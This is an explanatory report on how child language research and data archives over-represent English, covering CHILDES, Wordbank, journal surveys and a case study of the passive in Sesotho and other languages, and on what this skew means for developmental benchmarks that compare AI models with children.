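# The English skew in child language data and what it means for multilingual developmental benchmarks

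## How child language is studied and how AI models are compared with children

Child language acquisition is the study of how children learn to understand and speak the language or languages around them. Researchers record children at home, question their parents, and run experiments in which children look at or point to pictures. More recently, psychologists and computer scientists have also compared the results with the behaviour of AI models that learn language from text or, for vision-language models, from text and images together. A developmental benchmark is a test that scores a model by comparing it with children or on abilities that children acquire.

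Most child language data come from children learning English. "English skew" means the over-representation of English, and of languages close to it, in studies, archives and tests. The skew carries over to benchmarks because they can compare a model only with children researchers have already tested.

### Where data about children come from

One long-standing method is to record a child at home and transcribe the speech. *Novel methodology to examine cognitive and experiential factors in language development* describes the classic study, which followed two children, Adam and Eve, with two-hour tape recordings every two weeks for a year. The sample was probably this small because transcription is laborious. Many such transcripts are now in an open archive, the Child Language Data Exchange System (CHILDES). *Understanding Language Through TalkBank* (MacWhinney, 2025) reports that CHILDES covers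 47 languages and children from infancy to age 6, all in one transcription format.

Transcribing speech requires someone who knows the language well. For *Introducing the Ko Corpus of Korean Mother–Child Interaction*, ten native-speaking students trained in the conventions and transcribed the recordings, and one author then reviewed every transcript. *SES Differences in Children's Argumentative Production* recorded 468 hours of everyday talk in homes, which took seven years to collect and transcribe. Annotating grammar takes more work. In *Comparing Different Models of the Development of Verb Inflection*, a study of two Spanish-speaking children, the transcripts have an extra line showing each verb's conjugation and whether its ending is regular. Software can do some of this work, most reliably in English. MacWhinney reports that automatic tagging of 7,170 words from an English-language corpus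 produced one type of error, affecting three words. For other languages, native-speaker linguists still have to judge the tagging's accuracy.

Daylong recordings come from a small recorder that the child wears from morning to evening. Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2026) report in *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* that transcribing them by hand can take one to two hours per minute of audio. When they ran speech recognition on everything, the average word error rate was 51%. They then trained classifiers to pick out the utterances that the software could handle, which lowered the error rate to 16% but left 70% of the speech untranscribed. All four of their test collections were in English, and they expect the method to need checking where speech recognition is weaker.

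Vocabulary questionnaires require no transcription. Caregivers mark which words on a list their child understands or says. The best-known family of such lists is the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories. From the answers, researchers estimate each word's age of acquisition, usually the age at which half of the children know it. Translating the English list does not produce a good list for another language. *Consistency in Early Vocabulary* refers to the "tortilla problem", meaning that concepts do not map neatly from one culture to another, so a word that belongs on one list may have no proper counterpart on another.

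Coffey, Spelke and Snedeker (2025), in *Examining the lexical development of multilingual children in Ghana*, used an 88-word list made with the help of local consultants. Interviewers read it aloud to the caregivers of 937 children, in the caregivers' own language. Half of the children were also hearing at least one other language. O'Shannessy and colleagues describe a spoken word list app for Central Australia, covering Eastern and Central Arrernte, Western Arrarnta, Warlpiri and English. They consider English-only assessments bound to be unfair there because these can miss both words a child knows and real difficulties.

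Researchers can measure comprehension in infants and toddlers by recording where they look. The child sees two pictures and hears a recorded sentence such as "Look at the dog!", and the researcher measures the share of time the child looks at each picture. *DevBench* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a developmental benchmark for vision-language models, uses data of this kind from children between about 18 and 30 months old. To run the task in a new language, a laboratory needs recorded sentences in that language and pairs of pictures whose names its young speakers are likely to be learning.

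Older children can choose a picture themselves. They hear a word, such as "swordfish", and pick one of four images. Grammar tests work the same way with sentences. For "The brown horse chases the white dog", one of the wrong pictures might show a brown dog chasing a white horse. The wrong options need to be chosen as carefully as the right one, because they determine what a mistake can reveal. In one DevBench item, the wrong pictures for "lollipop" are candy, a doorbell and a crumb. Children who mostly pick the candy when they make a mistake have grasped something about the word, while children who pick all three wrong pictures equally often may be guessing. A group's response pattern is how its answers to one item are distributed across all the options, right and wrong.

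### What children hear and what models read

Child-directed speech is what adults and older children say to a young child. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as short and simple, with many repeated words and constructions, and mostly about everyday things nearby. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that sentences in CHILDES averaged 4.5 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), compared with 15.1 in the written text used to train the models. Child-directed speech is only part of children's input, because they also overhear adults talking to each other and later learn to read.

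Children hear far fewer words than AI language models are trained on. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound on what a child hears at about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five, and a lower bound at a tenth of that. A twenty-year-old who reads a great deal may have heard or read 400 million words. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on about 500 billion tokens, and Jumelet and colleagues report that contemporary models are trained on more than 10 trillion words. Frank estimated that the models of 2023 received up to five orders of magnitude more language than children and at least three orders more than the most literate adults.

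Some researchers train models on roughly as much language as a child hears, usually up to 100 million English words. That figure comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in training models on small amounts of text. As *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) explains, the organisers started from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, multiplied it by 12 years to get 24 to 84 million, and rounded up. Much less real child-directed speech is available. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) count only about 29 million English words in CHILDES, and English is the language with the most data.

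Matching the amount of data does not make the learning alike. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a model of vocabulary growth to questionnaires on 1,841 children: three samples learning American English, one Norwegian and one Japanese. In this model, the chance that a child says a word depends on the child's ability minus the word's difficulty, and ability grows with age as follows:

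ability = baseline efficiency + κ × log(age / reference age) + a constant

If κ (kappa) equals 1, each exposure to a word counts for the same amount at any age. If κ is larger, later exposures count for more. Frank's estimates for the five samples lay between 10.6 and 13.3. For small language models trained on 24 million words of English child-directed speech, the comparable figure clustered around 1, so only the children's learning sped up. The finding about children rests on parents' reports and statistical fit, with no experiment to show the cause. It holds in three languages, but the models had learned only English.

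### Why adult tests are a poor yardstick

In the 2023 article, Frank considers several possible reasons for the data gap: what infants bring from birth, their rich experience of the physical world, and the social interaction in which they hear language. Frank also says that some of the gap may come from differences in testing, since models often face complex reasoning problems while psychologists give children simple tasks with a lot of support.

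Tan and colleagues make the related complaint that researchers have mostly scored models trained on child-sized amounts of data on benchmarks that reflect adult performance. A four-year-old would also do badly on many of those benchmarks, for lack of vocabulary or working memory. Even tests that use a child's vocabulary usually don't include children's answers. In *Baby Scale*, for example, a small model trained on transcripts from 20 families picked the grammatical sentence in about 67% of pairs on a test called Zorro, where guessing gives 50%. Without children's answers to the same items, researchers can't tell whether that is better or worse than a three-year-old would do.

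Accuracy scores also don't show what kind of mistakes a learner makes. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) tests question formation in models trained on 8.5 million words of child-directed text, near the low end of what American children hear by age three. To turn "The boy who is running can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front because it belongs to the main clause. A learner who went by word order alone would move the first auxiliary and produce "Is the boy who running can swim?" Children between three and five get many such questions wrong, but they very rarely make that error. The models, however, favored questions based on word order alone. DevBench scores models on their response patterns because comparing these patterns can reveal such differences.

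### How languages differ

The question example depends on a feature of English, since many languages form yes/no questions without moving a verb. Typological diversity, the range of ways languages differ in sounds, word forms and sentence structure, matters for every method described above.

An English verb such as "speak" has two present-tense forms, "speak" and "speaks". Spanish *hablar* has six, and *hablo* on its own means "I speak". Turkish can put even more into one verb, and the single word *gelemedim* means "I could not come". A child learning Turkish therefore has far more word forms to learn, and a limit of 100 million words allows a different amount of content in Turkish than in English.

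In "The horse chases the dog", English speakers can tell which animal is being chased only from the word order. Japanese puts the verb last and marks the chaser with the particle *ga* and the chased animal with *o*, so the marked nouns can swap places without changing the meaning. A picture-test item that identifies English-speaking children who ignore word order would, in Japanese, mostly test whether children have learned the particles.

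Tone affects which mistakes are understandable in a picture test. In Mandarin, *mā* with a high level pitch means "mother" and *mǎ* with a dipping pitch means "horse". A child who is shown pictures of both and has not yet mastered the tones might reasonably look at the wrong one, a mistake that has no equivalent in an English test.

Jumelet and colleagues conclude that only evaluations across typologically diverse languages can substantiate a claim that a model is developmentally plausible, because the course of acquisition varies between languages and many children grow up with more than one. This standard is too strict for claims about learning English, but it seems right for claims about how children learn language in general, which is how people tend to read these comparisons.

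### What "bias" can mean

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that DevBench consists mainly of tasks for English speakers, which they attribute to the availability of datasets. They write that "more data is needed to construct a multilingual version of DevBench". The only group tested in another language was 73 infants in France, who looked at pairs of pictures, so no score on the benchmark depends on how a model handles words in any language but English. What data would a multilingual version need, and how much of what researchers know from English would apply to other languages?

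The most obvious bias in child language research is in the choice of languages. Kidd and Garcia (2022), in *How diverse is child language acquisition research?*, reviewed 45 years of articles in four journals. They found at least one article on about 103 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and the articles were heavily skewed towards English.

The choice of children and homes can also make data unrepresentative, even within a single language. Most articles in Kidd and Garcia's survey studied monolingual children, and Feng and colleagues kept only monolingual English-speaking families for *Baby Scale*. The famous claim that American children on welfare hear 30 million fewer words by age four than the children of professionals is based on 42 families in Kansas, as *The education word gap emerges by 18 months* points out. Six of the families were on welfare, and the researchers recorded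 each home for one hour a month. Homes vary a great deal even among families with similar schooling. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year* reports that, at both levels of maternal education, some families spoke over 35,000 words a day to their child and others fewer than 4,000. *Context-aware child-directed speech detection from long-form recordings* (2026) cites a study of a forager-farmer population in which child-directed speech is infrequent, so a corpus of child-directed speech in any language would misrepresent what those children hear.

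Adding languages to a benchmark does not by itself widen the range of homes it covers. A new sample of monolingual, middle-class families in Tokyo would add a language very unlike English but much the same kind of household. The Ghanaian questionnaire did more to widen the range of both languages and homes.

Kidd and Garcia found that the vast majority of the child language research they examined came from the Global North. Work on non-Indo-European languages from outside North America and Europe is growing, but relatively wealthy countries account for the increase. This matters in practice because transcripts, word lists and test sentences all depend on people who know the language. For most of the 45 languages in their collection of training text, Jumelet and colleagues put a researcher who was fluent in the language, or at least familiar with it, in charge of finding and checking the sources.

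## Counts of published studies and shared data, by language

### Four journals, 1974 to 2020

Kidd and Garcia surveyed the four main journals devoted to child language: *Journal of Child Language* (founded in 1974), *First Language* (1980), *Language Acquisition* (1990) and *Language Learning and Development* (2005). They went through each journal from its first issue to the end of 2020. For every article, they recorded the language or languages, the topic, whether the children were monolingual or multilingual, and the country where the authors worked.

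Their 103 or so languages are about 1.5% of the world's 7,000. An earlier version of the count, the conference abstract *How diverse is child language research?* (2021), breaks the languages down by family. It covers 2,834 papers, after excluding another 417, such as editorials and replies, that reported no substantially new analysis. Of the 104 languages it counts, 41 are Indo-European, the family that includes English, Spanish, Russian and Hindi. The other 63 come from 27 families.

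A few of the 63 non-Indo-European languages, notably Mandarin, Hebrew and Japanese, have a sizeable literature, but most have a single paper each. One paper might show when children start to use a certain verb ending, but it can't show how vocabulary, sounds and grammar develop together. A benchmark with several tasks needs results on all of them in the same language, so most of the 103 languages have very little published research to build one on.

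Nearly all the early papers were about English. English's lead shrank over the decades but remained large. Research on English, on other Indo-European languages and on the remaining languages covered broadly the same subjects. Researchers have therefore not neglected any one area of grammar or vocabulary outside English, though they have done much less work on each language.

The size of the survey's monolingual majority is uncertain because some articles did not say whether the children knew a second language. *Diversity in Bilingual Acquisition Research* (2022), a commentary on the survey, argues that the field needs both more studies of multilingual children and studies of more languages. A study of Spanish-English bilinguals in California, for example, helps meet the first need but does little for the second.

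Related fields are also skewed. According to the 2021 abstract, a 2011 analysis found that ten languages accounted for 85% of psycholinguistic studies of adults. Cheon, Garcia and colleagues report that research on child development in general draws mostly from North America.

### What the survey missed

The journal *First Language* published 21 commentaries on the survey. Kidd and Garcia (2022) answered them in one paper, *Where to from here?*. Two of the objections they discuss directly affect the 1.5% figure.

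Several commentators said the survey had missed much published work. Research on less-studied languages often appears in other journals, in books, or in languages other than English. Kidd and Garcia agreed, acknowledging that the journals' biases had kept some of this work out. They had chosen the four journals as a manageable sample of the field.

The psychologist Dan Slobin objected to calculating the share of languages studied out of all 7,000 of the world's languages, because adults no longer pass many of them on to children, so nobody can study how children acquire them.

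In their reply, Kidd and Garcia adjusted both numbers in the critics' favour. They halved the number of languages to 3,500 and nearly tripled the number studied to "a generous 300". By this count, 8.6% of languages have been studied (they give 8.5%), so more than nine in ten of the languages that children are now learning still have no acquisition research.

A review cited by Passmore, Hellwig and colleagues (2025) in *The Scientific and Cultural Cost of Convenience Sampling* allows a rough check of the 300 estimate. It covers the Papuan languages, a group of about 860 spoken in and around New Guinea, and found acquisition research on eight of them. The four-journal survey had missed six of those eight. If it missed three quarters of the studied languages everywhere outside the Indo-European family, the true number there would be 252 instead of 63, and adding the 41 Indo-European languages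 gives 293. This extrapolates from a single region, but it suggests that 300 is realistic and not especially generous. The review also suggests that a wider search would still find research on few languages, since eight out of 860 is less than 1%.

McLeod and Blake (2026), in *Global knowledge in 131 languages and dialects about children's speech development*, make the strongest recent case against the "unsubstantiated belief" that there are few resources for assessing and supporting multilingual children's speech. They have gathered 1,337 such resources on their website. Their total of 131 is higher than Kidd and Garcia's 103, but it counts dialects as well as languages and includes materials for speech therapy. A picture test of whether a child can pronounce certain consonants is useful to a therapist but gives a researcher little information about how the child learns grammar.

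Neither objection accounts for much of the skew. Two hundred more languages with one or two papers each would add a few hundred papers to a collection of about 3,000, and English would still be far ahead. Large national literatures in languages such as Chinese or Japanese might make more of a difference, since the survey covered only journals that publish in English. Including them would mostly add papers on languages already on the list.

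### How much of the variety among languages the studies cover

A list of 103 languages could still be a good sample if the languages differed enough from each other. Passmore and colleagues, who include Kidd and Garcia, tested this by combining the survey's data on 3,123 articles with Phoible, a database of the sounds each language uses, and Grambank, a database of grammatical features such as whether a language marks case.

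For each database, they counted the features that every pair of languages shared and used the counts to draw a map on which similar languages lie close together. They divided each map into cells holding about five languages on average and counted the papers on the languages in each cell. About a quarter of the cells on each map had at least one paper (28 of 109 on the sound map and 49 of 184 on the grammar map), and most of those had fewer than ten.

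At the other extreme, one cell held 51% of the papers on the sound map, and one cell held 40% on the grammar map. English occupies one cell on each map, so it can account for at most 40% of the papers on the grammar map, and any near neighbours in its cell account for part of that cell's share.

Each database behind the maps covers only about a third of the world's languages, and the researchers filled in about 24% of the grammar data by statistical estimation. What the maps show also depends on the size of their cells. Passmore and colleagues expect that the maps understate how much languages vary, which would make the coverage worse than it looks.

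The languages that are heavily represented in child language research also tend to have unusual grammars. Passmore and colleagues cite an earlier analysis which found that the languages of northwestern Europe, including English, Dutch, German and French, have an exceptional number of features that are rare elsewhere. On structural grounds, these languages would be a poor choice to represent all the others.

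Nearly half of the studied languages (48%) are national languages, which children also meet at school, in the media and in dealings with the state. Most unstudied languages have a much smaller public role. Many children learn them from the people around them, with little or no schooling in the language, and often use another language outside the home.

The four journals published an average of 51 papers a year between 1980 and 2000 and 90 a year between 2001 and 2020, but Passmore and colleagues found no statistical relationship between the number of papers and the number of new languages. The journals have added only about two new languages a year since 1974. At that rate, they would need almost a century to get from 103 languages to 300. Passmore and colleagues also cite a forecast that an average of 72 languages a year will lose their last child speakers.

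### Why the work concentrates on English

The simplest cause is convenience. Researchers tend to study the languages spoken around them, and the great majority of the authors in the survey worked in North America and Europe. Some did not even have to leave the house. Scaff, Loukatou and colleagues, in *Unweaving WEIRD Patterns in CHILDES*, examined 180 collections of recordings in the CHILDES archive and found that in nearly half of them the children had parents with research-related jobs. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic.)

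Researchers also favour English because they can draw on existing transcripts, standardised tests and software for tagging grammar. Those who study a language without these resources have to create them first, sometimes in a remote place, and may wait years to publish. Kidd and Garcia point out that universities and funders rarely give credit for the extra work. In *Sustaining Language Acquisition Research in Africa*, Omane, Isaiah and colleagues (2025) report from their own work in Ghana and Nigeria that local researchers often lack the money to collect data, and that families who have never heard of research on language development are less willing to take part.

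Journals have also contributed to the skew. Their editorial boards consist mostly of people from the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe. Leher Singh, another commentator, describes a bias in which readers take findings about well-studied groups to be about child development in general, and findings about other groups to be about culture. They would treat a word-learning experiment in Tagalog as a study of Tagalog, but the same experiment in English as a study of word learning in general. Kidd and Garcia write that they have met this bias themselves, in criticisms of their work on understudied languages that nobody would have made of work on common ones.

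The field also values theory above description. An account of what children say at each age in a previously unstudied language is hard to publish because it may not test a theory. Kidd and Garcia accept that theory matters but argue that it needs a representative set of observations, which they say the field lacks. They quote the psychologist Asifa Majid's remark that language tends to be "over-theorised and under-described". One commentator found that only one of six theoretical articles in a 2021 special issue of *Journal of Child Language* dealt with less-studied languages.

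Description has to come first for most of the world's languages, because a researcher can't design a careful comparison with a language whose basic facts nobody has recorded. Some commentators were mildly sceptical that plain description has much scientific value. They preferred careful comparisons, including those between well-known and closely related languages, where many other things stay the same. This preference seems right for testing a particular hypothesis.

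The evidence for these causes is mainly researchers' accounts of their own field, and no study has measured how much each cause contributes. If a shortage of researchers were the whole problem, the near doubling of papers should have brought in new languages faster, but the rate stayed flat at two a year. In *Some concrete steps for journal editorial boards*, Arunachalam, Deen and colleagues, writing as editors of *Language Acquisition*, propose changes journals can make, some of which they say are already in place at their own journal. They also accept that the problem requires changes beyond the journals.

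### Transcripts in CHILDES

Shared data matter more than published articles for work on AI models, because a model needs the speech itself. *Four Decades of Open Language Science* (Kempe, Brooks and Gillis, 2024) counted 436 open corpora, or sets of transcripts, in CHILDES. These contained about 74 million words from 16,382 children and the people talking with them. They covered 48 languages, counting Mandarin, Cantonese and Taiwanese Hokkien separately. The paper found an "Anglocentric bias" in the number of both corpora and children.

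The fullest breakdown by language is an older one in *Child Language Data Exchange System* (Gillis, 2014), which gives word counts for May 2013, when the archive had 50.4 million words in 39 languages. The following figures cover selected languages in its monolingual part, which leaves out bilingual children, story retellings and children with language disorders.

| Language | All words | Words from speakers other than the child studied | Share of monolingual part |
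|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18,092,984 | 13,772,058 | 42.2% |
| German | 4,764,145 | 3,334,142 | 11.1% |
| French | 2,740,080 | 2,019,858 | 6.4% |
| Indonesian | 2,346,273 | 1,606,552 | 5.5% |
| Spanish | 2,263,619 | 1,406,854 | 5.3% |
| Japanese | 1,792,528 | 1,000,938 | 4.2% |
| Mandarin | 789,138 | 570,647 | 1.8% |
| Turkish | 79,548 | 43,968 | 0.2% |
| Korean | 36,303 | 26,639 | 0.1% |
| Tamil | 15,470 | 11,662 | under 0.1% |

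In 2013, English made up 36% of the whole archive, not counting the English in the bilingual and clinical collections. The six languages with the most words accounted for three quarters of the words in the monolingual collections. Twelve of the 39 languages had fewer than 100,000 words each. The Arabic and Berber transcripts contained only what the children said, so they cannot be used to study what children hear.

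The third column lists 11,662 words for Tamil. A child hears that many in between a third of a day and three and a half days, based on Frank's upper and lower bounds for children's input. Word counts understate the amount of data in languages like Turkish, where a single word can carry the meaning of several English words. But English had 227 times as many words as Turkish, a gap far too large for differences in word structure to explain.

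The archive has since grown by almost half, and English's share appears to have changed little. Feng and colleagues report 29 million English words, which would be about 39% of the 74 million words that Kempe and colleagues counted. The percentage is approximate because the two counts may not include exactly the same corpora, but it is close to the 2013 figure.

Far fewer than 48 languages have enough speech for a fair comparison. *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) converts CHILDES transcripts in 31 languages into phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. To compare models across languages, the paper uses only the 11 largest sets of transcripts and cuts each one, including English, to roughly 500,000 words. Jumelet and colleagues faced the same shortage and had to use film subtitles or Wikipedia instead for several languages.

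The archive's index shows the imbalance. TalkBank's *CHILDES Corpora* lists separate English collections for North America, the United Kingdom, African American English and children with language disorders. It groups Quechua, Sesotho, Tagalog, Tamil and Turkish, which belong to five different language families, in a collection labelled "Other - 3".

Tools built on CHILDES can widen the gap further. Speech software needs accurate start and end times for each utterance, which the transcripts often lack. *CHILDES-Aligned Derived Corpus* (Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2026) provides corrected timing for 413 hours of children's speech, all of it in English, the language whose CHILDES data was already the most usable.

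### Bilingual children and missing homes

Bilingual and multilingual children are scarce in CHILDES. They make up about 7% of the children, and their corpora about 9% of the words, based on figures in Kempe and colleagues. These corpora cover 37 language combinations, most of which include English. In September 2025, *New German-English corpus available* (Quick, 2025) announced a very dense corpus of 211 hours of recordings of one boy, Fion, between the ages of two and almost four. It fills a gap, since CHILDES had no German-English bilingual corpus before, but it is another pairing with English.

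In *Demographic Biases in Naturalistic Language Recordings in the CHILDES Database*, Scaff, Loukatou and colleagues (2025) compared the recorded families with the populations of their countries. They found the corpora linguistically diverse but estimated that bilingual and multilingual households are under-represented. Wealthier countries, educated parents, cities and small households are over-represented. The families were also more urban than their own countries' populations, so a corpus from a new country may still not represent that country.

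These gaps overlap. In *Diversity as the Fuel of Theory*, their reply to six commentaries on the audit, Scaff, Loukatou and colleagues (2025) discuss the point that bilingual corpora come disproportionately from well-off families in Western cities, although most of the world's bilingual children grow up elsewhere. One of the commentaries, *Diversity as a Core Feature of Language Acquisition* (2025), also calls for more languages and for more variety among children and parents within each language.

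Omane and colleagues cite research in Accra, Ghana, where infants aged 3 to 12 months hear two to six languages. The infants in that sample heard 32 different combinations of languages, compared with 22 in all the bilingual corpora that Scaff and colleagues analysed. Omane and colleagues add that the analysis includes no indigenous African languages. That is true of the analysis as they describe it, but the CHILDES archive does have Sesotho and Berber, a tiny share of Africa's roughly 2,500 languages. In 2013 the Sesotho corpus had about 234,000 words.

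CHILDES has these gaps partly because it depends on researchers donating transcripts they made for their own purposes, so nobody decides which languages to add next. According to *The road to negation*, the designers of the ACQDIV database instead ran a clustering algorithm on large databases of linguistic features to choose languages that differ as much as possible in features such as word order, case marking and how much a single word can contain. The study follows only two children in each of five of these languages: Chintang (a language of Nepal), English, Indonesian, Sesotho and Turkish. This sample can show that something varies between languages, but two children are too few to show what is typical of any one language.

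### Questionnaires, video and day-long recordings

Wordbank, an open database of vocabulary questionnaires, has grown quickly. Penguin Random House's *The Wordbank Project*, a catalogue page for a book based on the database, reports data from more than 75,000 children in 29 languages or dialects. *The MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventories*, an update from the board that oversees the questionnaires, reports more than 80,000 completed forms in 38 languages. Wordbank's *New languages!* (2024) reports over 100,000 forms by February 2024. That release included Japanese, Estonian, Saudi Arabic and Catalan, along with new data for Korean, Finnish and French, and for French-English bilinguals.

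There are more forms than children, because parents in some studies fill in a questionnaire several times as their child grows. The book's count of languages includes dialects. Still, Wordbank's coverage is wide for the work involved, since questionnaires need no transcription. A form records which words a child knows, so researchers can use it to score a model. They can't use it to train one, because it doesn't record the speech from which the child learned those words.

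Like CHILDES, Wordbank depends on researchers contributing data they collected for other reasons. Pooling these datasets increases variety within a language. The advisory board notes in its update that most individual samples come from a single site, and that combined samples are likely to be considerably more representative, for instance in families' income and education.

Video is the narrowest of the shared resources. The most realistic training data for a vision-language model would be recordings from a camera on a child's head, because these contain both what the child hears and what is in view at that moment. Feng and colleagues describe the BabyView corpus as the largest of its kind, but it covers only English-speaking families, whom they call a small and selected group. A researcher could train a text model on child-directed speech from several languages in CHILDES, but there is no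 head-camera corpus on the scale of BabyView for Japanese or Turkish.

Daylong audio recordings come from a much wider range of places. Bergelson, Hamrick and colleagues (2023) assembled more than 2,500 of them, from children between 2 and 48 months old, for *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents*. The languages include English, Spanish, Dutch, Finnish, French, Swedish and Vietnamese, as well as Wolof from West Africa, Tsimane from the Bolivian lowlands and Yélî Dnye from an island off Papua New Guinea. No other resource described here includes so many children with such different ways of life.

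Most of this speech has not been transcribed, however. The study used speech technology to measure how much children vocalised and how much adults talked, which does not require knowing what anyone said. Training a language model on the recordings would need transcripts. Kocharov and colleagues mention one to two hours of work per minute of audio, so transcribing a single ten-hour recording by hand would take between 600 and 1,200 hours.

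Studies that need people to annotate the speech are much smaller. *A cross-linguistic examination of young children's everyday language experiences* (Bunce, Soderstrom and colleagues, 2024) used recordings of 69 children to compare how much speech adults addressed to children and to each other. The sample covered North American English, British English, Argentinian Spanish, Tseltal (a Mayan language of Mexico) and Yélî Dnye. English accounted for two of the five groups even in a study designed for comparison, although the other three are far more varied than CHILDES usually allows.

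### Thin evidence and wrong conclusions

Researchers can use these counts to identify the languages and homes they know little about, but not to show that any of their beliefs are false. If children everywhere learned a certain kind of word in the same way, a study of how English-speaking children learn it would also be right about children learning Tamil, however unrepresentative the sample.

Kidd and Garcia, who conducted the journal survey, comment on the CHILDES audit in *On convenience, diversity, and generalisability* (2025). Scaff and colleagues credit them with the fundamental question of whether circumstances such as income or family structure affect only how fast children learn, or also the mechanisms of learning. The audit can't answer this, and Scaff and colleagues leave it open, though they think theories should allow for differences in mechanism. If only the pace differs, test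 designers might be able to keep a benchmark task and collect new age norms for it. If children learn by different means, the same wrong answer could have different causes in two groups, and new norms would not fix that.

Biased data can also be enough for some purposes. *Don't Let Perfect be the Enemy of Good* (2025), another comment on the audit, accepts that researchers have to be careful with claims based on CHILDES, but argues that they can offset some of the bias by comparing corpora and computational models across languages. According to Scaff and colleagues, this comment and the founders of CHILDES also argue that an unrepresentative corpus can serve as an "edge case" for a universal claim. If a theory held that every child learns nouns before verbs, a few Sesotho-speaking children who clearly did the opposite would refute it, even if they all came from the same village. Researchers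 would need a much larger and more representative sample to find out how often Sesotho-speaking children learn verbs first, or at what age.

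## Studies of children that tested English-based findings in other languages

Several findings about English-speaking children were taken for facts about children in general, and researchers have since tested some of them in other languages. Blasi, Henrich and colleagues (2022) argue in *Over-reliance on English hinders cognitive science* that relying on English misleads researchers into focusing on features that English happens to have and extending results from English speakers to everyone else.

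One of their examples of steering is reading research, where models based on English treat awareness of individual speech sounds as essential, although in some other languages awareness of syllables matters more at first. An example of over-generalising is the "shape bias", the tendency of English-speaking toddlers to extend a new word to objects of the same shape. Researchers had assumed that all children could rely on shape from about the age of two, but the bias may not arise in children learning Tsimane in Bolivia.

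The focus on English can also shape tests of AI models. In *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) compared how 45 models and twelve English-learning children aged two to three used "a" and "the". They checked whether each learner combined both words freely with nouns and switched between them sensibly in conversation. No model trained on a similar amount of language matched the children on both counts. The test is a careful one for English, but it has no counterpart in Mandarin or Korean, which have no articles.

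Most of the evidence that Blasi and colleagues review comes from adults, so their argument may not hold equally well for children. The passive is a good place to check this because it is the most thoroughly studied case.

### The passive

In a passive sentence such as "The ball was kicked by John", the first noun is the thing acted on, and the doer comes last in a by-phrase that speakers can leave out. Researchers long believed that English-speaking children master passives only at about five. Reports gave a similar age for German-speaking children and an age of eight for Hebrew-speaking children.

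The linguists Hagit Borer and Kenneth Wexler proposed in 1987 that maturation causes the delay. In their account, a speaker forms a passive by moving the object into subject position, and the mental principle behind this movement develops only at four or five. A younger child who says "The lamp was broken" is using "broken" as an adjective, like "green". This would explain why English-speaking children rarely add a by-phrase, since a by-phrase would rule out the adjective reading. But if maturation sets the age, children should master the passive at about the same age in every language with the same kind of passive.

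Sesotho, a Bantu language of Lesotho and South Africa, forms its passive much as English does. The linguist Katherine Demuth reported in 1989 that children learning Sesotho used passives in everyday speech by the age of two years and eight months. These children might have been repeating phrases they had heard. *3-Year-olds' comprehension, production, and generalization of Sesotho passives* (Demuth, Moloi and Machobane, 2010) tested this possibility in three experiments, each with 16 children aged between two years eleven months and three years five months.

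In the picture task, Sesotho-speaking children heard sentences such as "Point to the picture where the girl is being carried by the boy" and chose between two pictures. They were right for 82% of active sentences and 73% of passive ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Adults scored 94% on both. English-speaking children have particular trouble with passives of verbs like "see", which don't describe a visible action. The Sesotho-speaking children scored 69% on these, still above chance. Adults also did worse on such verbs, mainly "see" and "help", so some of the children's errors probably came from unclear drawings.

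In the second experiment, the researchers showed children pictures, such as one of a girl kissing a boy, and asked what was happening to the boy. The children answered with a passive verb 98% of the time. The third experiment used two invented verbs for what some unfamiliar toys did. After hearing one of these verbs eight times, only in active sentences, the children used it in the passive in 95% of their answers about the doll that the action was done to. They couldn't have memorised those passive forms. The question in the third experiment contained a passive verb, which may have helped, but the question in the second did not.

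The picture task was too hard for many three-year-olds. Eleven could not sit still or point reliably during the warm-up, and four more scored at chance on simple active sentences, which left 16 of 31. The comprehension scores therefore come from the more attentive half of the group. Most of the children in the study had little experience of picture books.

Demuth attributes the early passive largely to what children hear. For Kline and Demuth (2010), in *Factors Facilitating Implicit Learning*, the evidence was 98 hours of recordings from rural Lesotho:

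| Speech to children | Passive verbs | Share of all verbs except "be" | Passives with a by-phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sesotho | 269 of 10,021 | 2.7% | 60% |
| English | 91 of 33,125 | 0.27% | 4% |

One reason for the difference is that Sesotho speakers can't normally make "who" the subject of a question, as in "Who cooked the food?" They usually ask the equivalent of "The food was cooked by who?" Adults ask young children a lot of questions, so the children hear plenty of passives that name the doer.

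Early acquisition of the Sesotho passive may have causes other than frequency. The passive ending *-w-* is unambiguous, and adjectives take quite different forms, so a child has no reason to confuse passives with adjectives. Demuth's earlier paper, *Subject, topic and Sesotho passive* (1990), links early acquisition to a rule that the subject of a Sesotho sentence must be the topic of the conversation. Because Sesotho has all these features at once, data from Sesotho alone can't show which of them matters.

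Other languages help separate the possible causes of early and late passives. Allen (1996), in *Aspects of Argument Structure Acquisition in Inuktitut*, followed four Inuit children in arctic Quebec for nine months and found that they used both basic and advanced passives early by English standards. Verb agreement may also help explain this, because an active verb in Inuktitut has to agree with both the doer and the thing acted on, while a passive verb agrees with only one. In K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala, children use passives of verbs like "see" as early as passives of verbs like "hit", and they hear adults use both.

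In *Early production of the passive in two Eastern Bantu languages*, Alcock, Rimba and Newton (2012) chose Kiswahili and Kigiriama, two languages of Kenya, because they lack some of these features. Passives are frequent in both, but speakers can also ask "Who cooked the food?" in the active. An active verb agrees with its object only if the object is a person. Even so, recordings of 15 children showed that they used the passive productively from two years and one month. Alcock and colleagues conclude that frequency is the most plausible explanation for this early use. This seems reasonable, but both languages also have a consistent passive ending, so the comparison doesn't rule out clear marking as a cause.

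Supporters of maturation explained cases like Sesotho differently. Crawford (2004) describes their view that children produce something like a passive early only if the language has a simpler construction that sounds the same. Kline and Demuth reply that Sesotho has no such construction, since its adjectives and passives differ in both form and grammar.

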